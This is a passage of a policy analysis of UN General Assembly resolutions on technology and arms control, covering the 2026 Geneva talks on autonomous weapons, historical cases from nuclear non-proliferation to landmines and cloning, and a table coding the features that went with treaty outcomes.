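The experts, under a Dutch chair, then worked on a single draft that they revised after each session. It took a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war. They would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and would keep human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. The first tier would change little, because such weapons are already illegal. The second would give states more specific duties than existing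 law does. In September 2025, a group of 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The experts agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The agreement had a price. In a summary of a Washington Post investigation, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the document on the final day. They removed:

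- a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- a provision on ethical considerations in their use;
- a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.

The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, so the deletions are well supported. The reasons for them are less clear because neither government commented. The requirement for human review may have worried armed forces most, since it could also have covered software that suggests targets to human commanders.

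In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly had asked the CCW parties to complete this work, and they did. But the United States and Russia, which had both voted against it, had the most influence on the completed text.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW is a framework convention, so its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. Each protocol is its own treaty and binds only the parties that accept it. Supporters of binding rules wanted the Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, to order negotiations on a new protocol.

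In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the subject, circulated a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The First Committee voted on 29 October.

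A dispute over who could speak nearly prevented the conference from discussing any of this. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", with any party able to stop them. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia's objection was directed at the European Union. The EU had attended as an observer since 1995 and had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings had ended without adopting an agenda. Russia then blocked the conference's agenda on its opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. The United States, the other main opponent of a treaty, was among the countries that objected to Russia's conditions.

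Once substantive talks began, almost every draft weakened the mandate. The table follows the sequence in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | Starting point |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Every operative part now in dispute |
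| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty likely but no longer certain |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No presumption of a protocol |
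| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding content |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate" | No mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The alternative under discussion on Thursday evening used the 2023 mandate's wording, "consider and formulate", so it would have continued the existing talks. The last changes came after Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. It is unclear whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 text on its own, because Russia's refusal meant that it did not need to.

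The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. According to the legal news service Jurist, the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028, draft provisions, and recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". There is some basis for this, since the experts' task has grown from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's concern is more serious, because the parties disagreed about binding rules in 2021 and have only postponed the decision again. At the present pace, they will have discussed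 the subject for fifteen years by the end of 2028 without settling it.

### How many states want a treaty?

Fewer states supported more specific requests. In late October, 163 states voted for negotiations on an unspecified instrument. By the middle of the conference, 98 supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Fifty had signed the call for a strict mandate, and about a dozen backed a one-year deadline.

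These figures are not fully comparable. The Assembly has 193 members and the CCW 128 parties, so 98 is a large majority of those that could take part in Geneva. The campaign also has an interest in a high figure, and being "open to" a treaty does not commit a government to anything. But a state that did not sign the joint call may still have supported it. Even so, the Assembly vote overstated the number of governments prepared to press for a treaty soon.

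Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), also citing Guardian reporting, puts the number of countries pushing for a new law at more than 100. By either figure, the supporters were a clear majority of the parties but did not include the two countries whose objections decided the outcome.

### The arguments for and against binding rules

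Most governments at the conference argued that existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will strike, or exactly when and where, has little basis for either judgement. Supporters of a treaty therefore want rules on how long such a weapon may operate, over what area and against which targets.

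Others object on moral grounds. After voting for the 2023 resolution, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In this view, even software that could work out what the law allows could not determine what is ethical. If this is right, better accuracy would not make the weapons acceptable.

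Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC want rules in place before armed forces come to depend on autonomous weapons. Guterres called in 2023 for a binding agreement by 2026. He and the ICRC repeated their appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

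The United States and Russia both maintain that existing law is enough. The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with that law, and accepts voluntary guidelines. It has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so protect civilians. Russia says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Britain has also argued that existing law is adequate, and it did not join the October call for a mandate.

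Opponents have another reason for caution: a government could comply with a treaty without ever knowing whether its enemy did. Drones already fall into the worst of Vaynman and Volpe's categories for arms control, and a limit on autonomy is even harder to verify. A drone that needs a human to approve each strike may look identical to one that does not, and an operator may be able to switch between the two modes with a software setting.

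The argument that existing law is enough is strong against a ban on weapons that are already unlawful. It is weaker on how much control a human must keep, because governments interpret the existing rules on this differently. A binding text could settle that question without banning any weapons. In September, however, the American and Russian delegations removed a provision that would have helped settle it, which suggests that they objected to the rule itself as well as to a treaty.

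Some analysts have looked for options between a ban and no rules. In 2013 the American legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban would fail and might prevent the development of weapons that reduce civilian harm. They proposed that the United States and like-minded governments publish their own standards and gradually turn them into shared norms. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on American policy for these weapons, considered several limited options, including prohibiting only autonomous weapons that target people and agreeing on a general principle about human judgement in war.

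Few of the proposals in Geneva were for a total ban. Since about 1980, navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and the two-tier approach would restrict such defences without prohibiting them. The middle position therefore covers much of what treaty supporters were already asking for.

But a moderate proposal may not win over the main objectors. On Friday night the majority offered a text with both binding and non-binding parts, close to what these analysts recommend, and Russia still would not accept it. The voluntary route has a similar limit, since more than fifty states have endorsed the political declaration on military AI and autonomy that the United States launched in 2023, but Russia and China have not.

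### Use in war during the talks

When the talks began in 2014, delegates mostly discussed weapons that did not yet exist. By November 2026, one reason for demanding a treaty was the growing use of drones in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars, according to Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

A person steers most of those drones or chooses their targets, so they are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Autonomy has spread mainly as an answer to jamming. If the enemy cuts the radio link, a drone with the right software can still follow a target that its operator has already selected. Letting the software select the target is a small further technical step. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish whether the drones had chosen whom to attack.

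According to the Associated Press, activists say armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. Outsiders can rarely confirm such reports because the wreckage seldom shows whether a human approved the strike.

The trend could help a treaty if visible harm increases public pressure, as happened after the Chernobyl accident, but armed forces also see how useful the weapons are in war. Ukraine's abstention in 2024 fits this second effect, since it was developing autonomous drones to defend itself against a larger army. Delay therefore probably favours the opponents of a treaty, unless a particularly shocking attack changes the politics.

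### What the consensus rule explains

The parties to the CCW have agreed on no new rules for any weapon since 2003, when they adopted a protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war. In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". If consensus is required, a state willing to withhold its agreement can obtain far more than its single vote would justify.

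In Geneva, the majority weakened its own proposal several times in one night, before anyone had formally blocked the mandate, because it needed Russia's agreement. Russia could wait for the next offer. The committee that drafted the cybercrime treaty avoided this problem because it could decide by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus.

The rule does not explain why Russia and the United States opposed a mandate. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so both could have let others negotiate one and then declined to join. They may have feared that a protocol would affect them even if they stayed out. Other governments, courts and the public might have judged their conduct by it. Its rules might also have developed into customary law, and both states would have had to keep objecting as they developed to avoid being bound.

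A different voting rule would therefore have produced a mandate in November 2026, and perhaps a treaty by 2028, but it would not have limited the largest military powers. The Assembly's majority could pass a resolution over Russian and American objections, but it could only ask the CCW to negotiate.

### Three routes to a treaty

The experts could still produce a binding protocol under the CCW. The mandate does not exclude one, and a protocol would have the best chance of covering the states that matter most, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to the convention. But Russia and the United States would have to accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026. Since the parties must also decide the legal form by consensus, either country can let the drafting continue and object at the end. A change of government in Washington is unlikely before the mandate expires,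 because the next presidential inauguration is in January 2029.

The General Assembly could instead set up its own negotiating committee and allow it to vote, as it did for cybercrime. The 163 votes in October far exceed the two-thirds majority of members voting that such a decision might need. But some of those governments want to keep the subject in the CCW, where the main military powers take part, and might not support a move to New York. None of the four texts asked for such a committee. Cybercrime is also a limited precedent, because rules on autonomous weapons would restrict the negotiating governments' own armed forces. A committee in New York would still give a say to the many African and small island states that have not joined the CCW.

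Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines in 1997. The day before the conference was due to open, Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process". Belgium, one of the group of seven that could lead it, had warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. In a parallel process, states that want a treaty could write demanding rules without offering concessions to Russia. The rules would at first apply mainly to countries that build few of these weapons, but they could still affect others if the parties refused to buy, host or supply parts for prohibited systems. Many European supporters depend on American forces for their defence, however, and might hesitate to sign.

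The supporters do not have to choose one route immediately. Preparing a conference elsewhere could put pressure on the talks in Geneva, but it could also give opponents an excuse to stop cooperating there. Waiting until 2028 avoids that risk but gives armed forces two more years to buy autonomous weapons and build their plans around them.

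## Other technologies: nuclear spread, the seabed, driftnets, landmines, cloning and the arms trade

The resolutions on outer space, computer networks and autonomous weapons cover only three fields and are unusually famous, so this section widens the comparison to seven resolutions on other technologies. In each, the General Assembly called for limits on a technology or on trade in it, or for talks about such limits, and enough time has passed to see what followed. Five passed near-unanimously. The other two, on human cloning and a nuclear weapons ban, divided the Assembly, so they help show how much a large majority matters.

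These seven are not a random sample, because people mostly write about resolutions that led to something. A treaty followed five of them, a far higher share than one should expect for Assembly resolutions in general.

The table shows plenary votes (for–against–abstaining). Intervals for treaties run from the resolution to the day the treaty opened for signature.

| Subject | Resolution | Vote | What followed | Interval |
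|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1665 (XVI), 1961 | Without a vote | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 6 years 7 months |
| Deep seabed | 2749 (XXV), 1970 | 108–0–14 | Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | 12 years |
| Driftnet fishing | 46/215, 1991 | Without a vote | Most large fleets stopped; no global treaty | 1 year |
| Landmines | 51/45 S, 1996 | 155–0–10 | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 1 year |
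| Arms trade | 61/89, 2006 | 153–1–24 | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 6 years 6 months |
| Human cloning | 59/280, 2005 | 84–34–37 | No treaty | – |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 71/258, 2016 | 113–35–13 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 9 months |

### The Irish resolution on nuclear spread

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that the nuclear powers promise to stop supplying nuclear weapons to other countries, and that those countries promise not to make any. The historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, recounts that Aiken first won only a committee vote on a paragraph about the danger of nuclear weapons spreading, by 37 to none with 44 abstentions. NATO members feared that his idea would interfere with American plans to share nuclear weapons with them. Two years later the UN General Assembly passed a full resolution, *Prevention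 of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960), by 68 to none with 26 abstentions, according to the voting record.

The third Irish resolution, 1665 (XVI), passed without a vote on 4 December 1961. In it, the UN General Assembly (1961) called on all states to use their "best endeavours" to secure an international agreement. Under it, nuclear states would promise not to hand over control of their nuclear weapons or share the information needed to make them, and other states would promise not to make or otherwise acquire control of such weapons.

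Irish diplomats worked hard for this unanimity. Ronan (1961), in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential report to Dublin, explained that France would have abstained in a vote. The Irish suggested adoption by acclamation, and the French agreed "with some reluctance". To please the Soviet Union, Ireland had also moved a reference to inspection from the operative part to the preamble. The text covered control of the weapons but not where they were stationed, so American weapons could stay in Europe under American control. According to a United Nations table, a rival text, an inquiry into the terms on which countries might refuse to host such weapons, passed on the same day by only 58 to 10, with 23 abstentions.

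Negotiating the treaty took more than six years. The Soviet Union objected to an American plan for a joint NATO nuclear fleet, which the United States gave up in the mid-1960s. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave both superpowers another reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1965 the Assembly asked a disarmament committee of eighteen states in Geneva to negotiate a treaty. The superpowers submitted identical drafts to the committee in August 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

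The first two articles of the treaty closely follow the Irish exchange of promises. The negotiators added inspections, a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a duty to negotiate on disarmament. The Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). France, which had wanted to abstain in 1961, abstained this time and joined the treaty only in 1992. India's delegate had supported the Irish text but warned that it might have little effect. India also abstained in 1968, never joined, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

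Ireland supplied the central bargain, but the superpowers were already moving towards it. Ronan attributed the stronger text of 1961 partly to American and Soviet disarmament declarations that year, both of which allowed for early steps against nuclear spread. O'Driscoll adds that Aiken had waited for John F. Kennedy to become president, because the United States was unwilling to overrule its allies before then. Both accounts rely mainly on Irish records, which may exaggerate Ireland's influence.

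### The seabed principles and the Law of the Sea

In the 1960s companies hoped to mine the deep ocean floor for nodules, lumps of mineral that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Poorer countries feared that the few states with the technology would take everything. On 17 December 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2749 (XXV), the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor*, by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and the Soviet Union abstained. The resolution declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind", ruled out claims to it, and called for a treaty to govern mining and share the benefits. In a companion resolution, 2750, the Assembly called a conference on the law of the sea for 1973.

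The conference finished the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982. The convention covers almost every use of the oceans, and its rules on shipping and coastal waters were much less controversial than those on seabed mining. Under the mining rules, an international authority would license miners and run its own mining enterprise. Private companies could be required to sell their technology to that enterprise, and the rules limited production. President Ronald Reagan's administration rejected these terms, and the United States voted against the convention, which the conference adopted by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

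Most industrial countries then stayed out of the convention. By 1993 enough developing countries had ratified it for it to enter into force the next year, and neither side wanted a seabed authority without the states that could pay for it. In July 1994 the Assembly adopted an agreement that officially concerned only the "implementation" of the mining rules but in substance amended them. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and gave the largest economies more influence over decisions. Germany, Japan, Britain and France joined soon afterwards. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it or joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

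The principle of common heritage did become binding, but negotiators did not find mining terms that most industrial states would accept until 1994. The United States supported the principle in 1970, before anyone had worked out what states would have to give up. States had already divided over a more immediate demand in 1969, when the Assembly called on them not to exploit the deep seabed until a regime existed. That resolution passed by only 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States did not regard the resolution as binding and passed its own seabed mining law in 1980.

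### The driftnet moratorium and American trade law

Large driftnets, up to about 30 miles long, hang in the water like curtains and kill dolphins, turtles and seabirds along with the intended catch. In 1989 the Assembly recommended that high-seas driftnet fishing stop by mid-1992, unless joint scientific analysis supported safeguards. Japan, which had the largest fleet, had first offered a rival text asking for more research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driftnet Fishing Issue Still Tangled*.

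Resolution 46/215 of 20 December 1991 removed the scientific exception. The UN General Assembly's *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources* (1991) was unusually exact, calling for a 50% cut in driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and a complete moratorium on the high seas by 31 December 1992. It passed without a vote and, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Adopts Global Drift-Net Ban* (1991) reported, without any provision for enforcement. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had opposed a ban, agreed to comply.

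The big Asian fleets largely stopped using these nets on the high seas by the deadline, although some illegal fishing continued. A regional treaty already banned long driftnets in the South Pacific, and the European Union later adopted laws against them, but states never concluded a global treaty on driftnets.

American trade law probably explains much of this compliance. Under a 1971 law, the Pelly Amendment, the president may ban fish imports from a country that undermines conservation agreements. *Recent Applications Of United States Laws To Conserve Marine Species Worldwide* (Duff, 1996) reports that the American government formally cited Taiwan and South Korea over driftnets in 1989 and again in 1991. The government never imposed sanctions, but the threat was considerable, because in 1990 the United States imported fish products worth USD 363 million from Taiwan and USD 335 million from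 South Korea (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Taiwan then promised to stop using driftnets. Its spokesman said it had earlier respected the UN resolution "in principle" without making a final decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Agrees to Ban Drift Nets*.

It also seems unlikely that the vote alone changed these fleets' behaviour, because only Japan, of the three fishing powers, had been part of the 1989 consensus. Taiwan was not a UN member and South Korea joined only in September 1991, so neither had made a promise in the Assembly that it could be embarrassed about breaking.

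The resolutions still mattered to the American campaign. In 1990 Congress made it official policy to carry out the Assembly's moratorium, and a 1992 law requires import bans on countries that keep using the nets and do not agree to stop within ninety days. The UN text gave Washington an agreed rule and a deadline, without which its threats would have looked more like protection for American fishermen. American officials were less eager to enforce the rule against an ally. Environmental groups had to sue before a trade court ordered the government, in March 1996, to identify Italy as a country whose boats still used driftnets.

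Duff also cites critics who doubted the science behind the ban and the Assembly's authority to impose it. But enforcement has continued. National Fisherman reports that an American patrol operation, which began with the moratorium, now looks for all kinds of illegal fishing across the North Pacific.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them, and they keep killing civilians long after a war ends. In 1995 and 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. In October 1996 Canada held a conference in Ottawa and invited governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

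The United States introduced a resolution in the First Committee a month later. In resolution 51/45 S, the Assembly urged states to pursue a binding agreement against the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 10 December 1996 by 155 votes to none. Ten states abstained: Belarus, China, Cuba, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Syria and Turkey (United Nations press release, 1996).

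The resolution did not say where states should negotiate. The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, which includes China and Russia and decides by consensus. Canada and its partners negotiated outside the UN, and their final conference in Oslo could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The American delegation asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban applied. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 states signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997.

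The resolution doesn't deserve much credit for the treaty, because Canada had started the process before the vote and the draft already welcomed the Ottawa declaration. The vote did show that opposition was limited, but it was a poor guide to what the resolution's main sponsor would do. The United States later abstained on the Assembly's resolutions supporting the treaty, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the UNGA Mine Ban Treaty Resolution*.

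The United States nevertheless followed most of the treaty's rules for many years. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. This is some evidence that a treaty can affect a state that hasn't joined it, although the United States may have had little need for these mines. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on their use.

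Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined, and none of them had abstained in 1996. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not allow withdrawal during an armed conflict, so it announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not permit suspension either.

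Landmines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). More than 160 states remain in the mine ban treaty, so the ban has not collapsed, but the states that left now think they may need the weapon.

### The arms trade

The Assembly took a cautious first step in December 2006 with Resolution 61/89, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on a possible treaty setting common standards for trade in conventional weapons, and to set up a group of experts. The vote was 153 to 1, with 24 abstentions. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, voted against, and Russia and China abstained.

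The United States changed its policy after Barack Obama became president, and in October 2009 it agreed to negotiations on condition that the conference decide by consensus. The Assembly scheduled the conference for 2012, but it ended without a treaty after the United States, followed by Russia and others, asked for more time. A second conference, in March 2013, produced a text that Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked. Supporters then took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The consensus rule had kept the United States in the talks, and moving to a vote meant that three states could no longer block the treaty.

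Under the treaty, a state must refuse to export weapons if it knows they would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It must also assess the risk of other serious violations before approving a sale. Many European exporters already applied similar tests, so the treaty required little change from them. Britain and France, both parties to the treaty, continued to supply Saudi Arabia with weapons during its war in Yemen, although campaigners objected that the treaty forbade this.

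Votes were again a weak predictor of who would join. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. China abstained in 2006 and 2013 but joined in 2020. Russia and India have not joined.

### Human cloning

The cloning talks began with broad agreement. After the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. In December 2001, the Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution, proposed by France and Germany, that set up a committee to consider a convention against reproductive cloning.

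The dispute was over research cloning, which creates an embryo to obtain stem cells and does not produce a baby. The United States, Costa Rica, Italy and many Catholic countries wanted a treaty against both research and reproductive cloning, because they considered destroying embryos wrong. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide on research cloning. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the subject for two years. The plenary later shortened the delay to one year.

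Neither side in the cloning debate could get the treaty it wanted, so they settled for a declaration. In resolution 59/280 of 8 March 2005, the Assembly called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The wording lets governments disagree about whether research cloning is incompatible with either. Even so, only 84 states voted for it, while 34 voted against and 37 abstained. Britain, China, France and South Korea were among the opponents, and Britain said at once that the text would not affect its research.

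More than twenty years later, there is still no UN treaty on human cloning. Many countries ban reproductive cloning in their own laws, but several of those laws are older than the declaration, including Britain's 2001 law. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning might well have succeeded in 2002. It failed because supporters of a total ban would not accept a text that implicitly permitted research cloning. This suggests that combining an agreed rule with a disputed one can prevent both from being adopted.

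### The nuclear weapons ban

The Assembly first declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in November 1961, by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. It also raised the possibility of a conference to ban them, but no such conference met for more than fifty years. The Irish resolution of the following month asked the nuclear powers to give up much less, and they accepted it.

In October 2016 Austria, Ireland, Mexico and other states proposed negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons without waiting for the nuclear powers. The General Assembly adopted the proposal as Resolution 71/258 on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, as did most NATO members. *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, describes the resulting conference as the first multilateral talks on nuclear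 disarmament in over twenty years. Under the resolution, the conference followed the Assembly's rules of procedure, so a majority could adopt a text over objections.

Nearly all the opponents stayed away, which made agreement easier. In July 2017 the conference adopted a complete ban by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty opened for signature that September and entered into force in January 2021.

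This was the fastest of the seven cases, although the vote for the resolution was one of the most divided. But the treaty has changed little for its parties, nearly all of which had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope that it will gradually make these weapons less acceptable, as they believe happened with landmines. Some pension funds and banks have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed states have so far continued to modernise their arsenals.

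### Cases a sceptic would add

A sceptic would object that this list leaves out resolutions that passed easily and were then forgotten. One way to find some is to look at everything the Assembly adopted on a single day. On 10 December 1996, the plenary adopted the landmine resolution and 44 others on disarmament, according to the United Nations press release. At least five of the 44 received no votes against and looked towards new worldwide rules or negotiations on weapons.

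| Subject | Vote | What the Assembly wanted | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 155–0–10 | A binding ban | Treaty in 1997 |
| Nuclear security assurances | 125–0–45 | A binding promise to protect states without nuclear weapons | No worldwide treaty |
| Arms race in outer space | 126–0–44 | Progress towards an agreement | No treaty |
| Transfers of military high technology | 161–0–8 | International rules | No general treaty |
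| Radioactive waste | Without a vote | Attention to waste in talks on a weapons convention | No convention |
| New weapons of mass destruction | Without a vote | Measures to prevent them, and a review of the need for negotiations | No general treaty |

Only one of the six resolutions, the one on landmines, led to a treaty, and a group of governments had already set a deadline for it. The resolution on military technology had slightly more support but did not lead to a treaty. This count is rough because it covers one day and one committee, and some of the resolutions asked for very little. Several were also repeated every year, and a first resolution on a new subject may be more likely to lead to a treaty.

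Supporters of UN resolutions could add successes. In 1974 the Assembly took up a Soviet proposal to ban altering the weather or the environment as a weapon of war, and a convention opened for signature in 1977. In 2006 the Assembly called for protecting deep-sea habitats from bottom trawling, and regional fishing organisations closed some areas to trawlers. Other additions would be harder to classify. The Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Thirty years later the treaty has still not entered into force, because several of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Yet only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

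## Which features went with a treaty, with uptake or with neither

Seventeen resolutions are enough to rule out some simple explanations of why treaties follow, but too few to prove a general rule. The table below has one row per subject. The two space resolutions of 1963 share a row, and one year's resolution represents the long series on an arms race in space. Fourteen of the resolutions were near-unanimous and are old enough to judge. Two divided the Assembly, and the first autonomous weapons resolution is too recent to judge.

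### The coding rules

Y, P and N mean yes, partly and no.

- Leading states: "All" means that every leading state in the UN voted for the text or joined the consensus. "Split" means that at least one opposed it or abstained, and "None" that all did. This column covers votes only, not whether a state wanted a treaty.
- Mandate: the Assembly told a named body or conference to negotiate a binding text, either at once or within ten years. "Partial" means that the instruction covered only some of the rules, or asked a body to consider a treaty or draft principles for one. A request to a forum outside the Assembly's control counts only if that forum agreed to negotiate.
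- Standing body: within a year of the vote, a continuing committee had the subject on its agenda.
- Precise: two governments would usually agree on whether an act broke the rule that the Assembly stated or asked for.
- Verifiable: other states could detect most violations without intrusive inspections.
- Military value: armed forces already relied on whatever the rule would restrict.
- Rival forum: dissatisfied states promoted a different text elsewhere, or (P) in the same forum.
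- Outcome: the strongest result so far. A treaty counts once states have finished the text, and the brackets show how many leading states joined it. "Uptake" does not imply that the resolution caused the conduct.

| Subject | Resolution | Vote | Leading states | Mandate | Standing body | Precise | Verifiable | Military value | Rival forum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear spread | 1665 (1961) | Consensus | All | Later | Y | Y | P | Y | N | Treaty (all) |
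| Space principles | 1962 (1963) | Consensus | All | Partial | Y | P | Y | N | N | Treaty (all) |
| Deep seabed | 2749 (1970) | 108–0–14 | Split | At once | Y | P | Y | N | N | Treaty (some) |
| Satellite television | 2916 (1972) | 102–1 | Split | Partial | Y | N | Y | N | N | Neither |
| Remote sensing | 41/65 (1986) | Consensus | All | None | Y | P | Y | N | N | Uptake |
| Driftnets | 46/215 (1991) | Consensus | All | None | N | Y | Y | N | N | Uptake |
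| Nuclear power in space | 47/68 (1992) | Consensus | All | None | Y | P | P | P | N | Neither |
| Landmines | 51/45 S (1996) | 155–0–10 | Split | None | N | Y | P | Y | Y | Treaty (none) |
| Benefits of space | 51/122 (1996) | Consensus | All | None | Y | N | N | N | N | Neither |
| Reproductive cloning | 56/93 (2001) | Consensus | All | Partial | N | Y | N | N | P | Neither |
| Arms race in space | 61/58 (2006) | 178–1–1 | Split | None | Y | N | N | P | P | Neither |
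| Arms trade | 61/89 (2006) | 153–1–24 | Split | Later | N | N | P | Y | N | Treaty (some) |
| Space debris | 62/217 (2007) | Consensus | All | None | Y | P | Y | N | N | Uptake |
| Cyber norms | 70/237 (2015) | Consensus | All | None | N | N | N | Y | Y | Uptake |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 71/258 (2016) | 113–35–13 | None | At once | N | Y | P | Y | Y | Treaty (none) |
| Cybercrime | 74/247 (2019) | 79–60–33 | Split | At once | N | N | Y | N | Y | Treaty (not in force) |
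| Autonomous weapons | 78/241 (2023) | 152–4–11 | Split | None | Y | N | N | P | Y | Open |

The satellite television row starts with the 1972 request for principles rather than the 1982 principles themselves. *General Assembly Resolution on International Convention on Use of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1972) records only one vote against, so it is a useful example of a near-unanimous resolution that failed. A decade later, in *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982), the UN General Assembly still recalled "the importance of concluding an international agreement or agreements".

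### How many treaties followed

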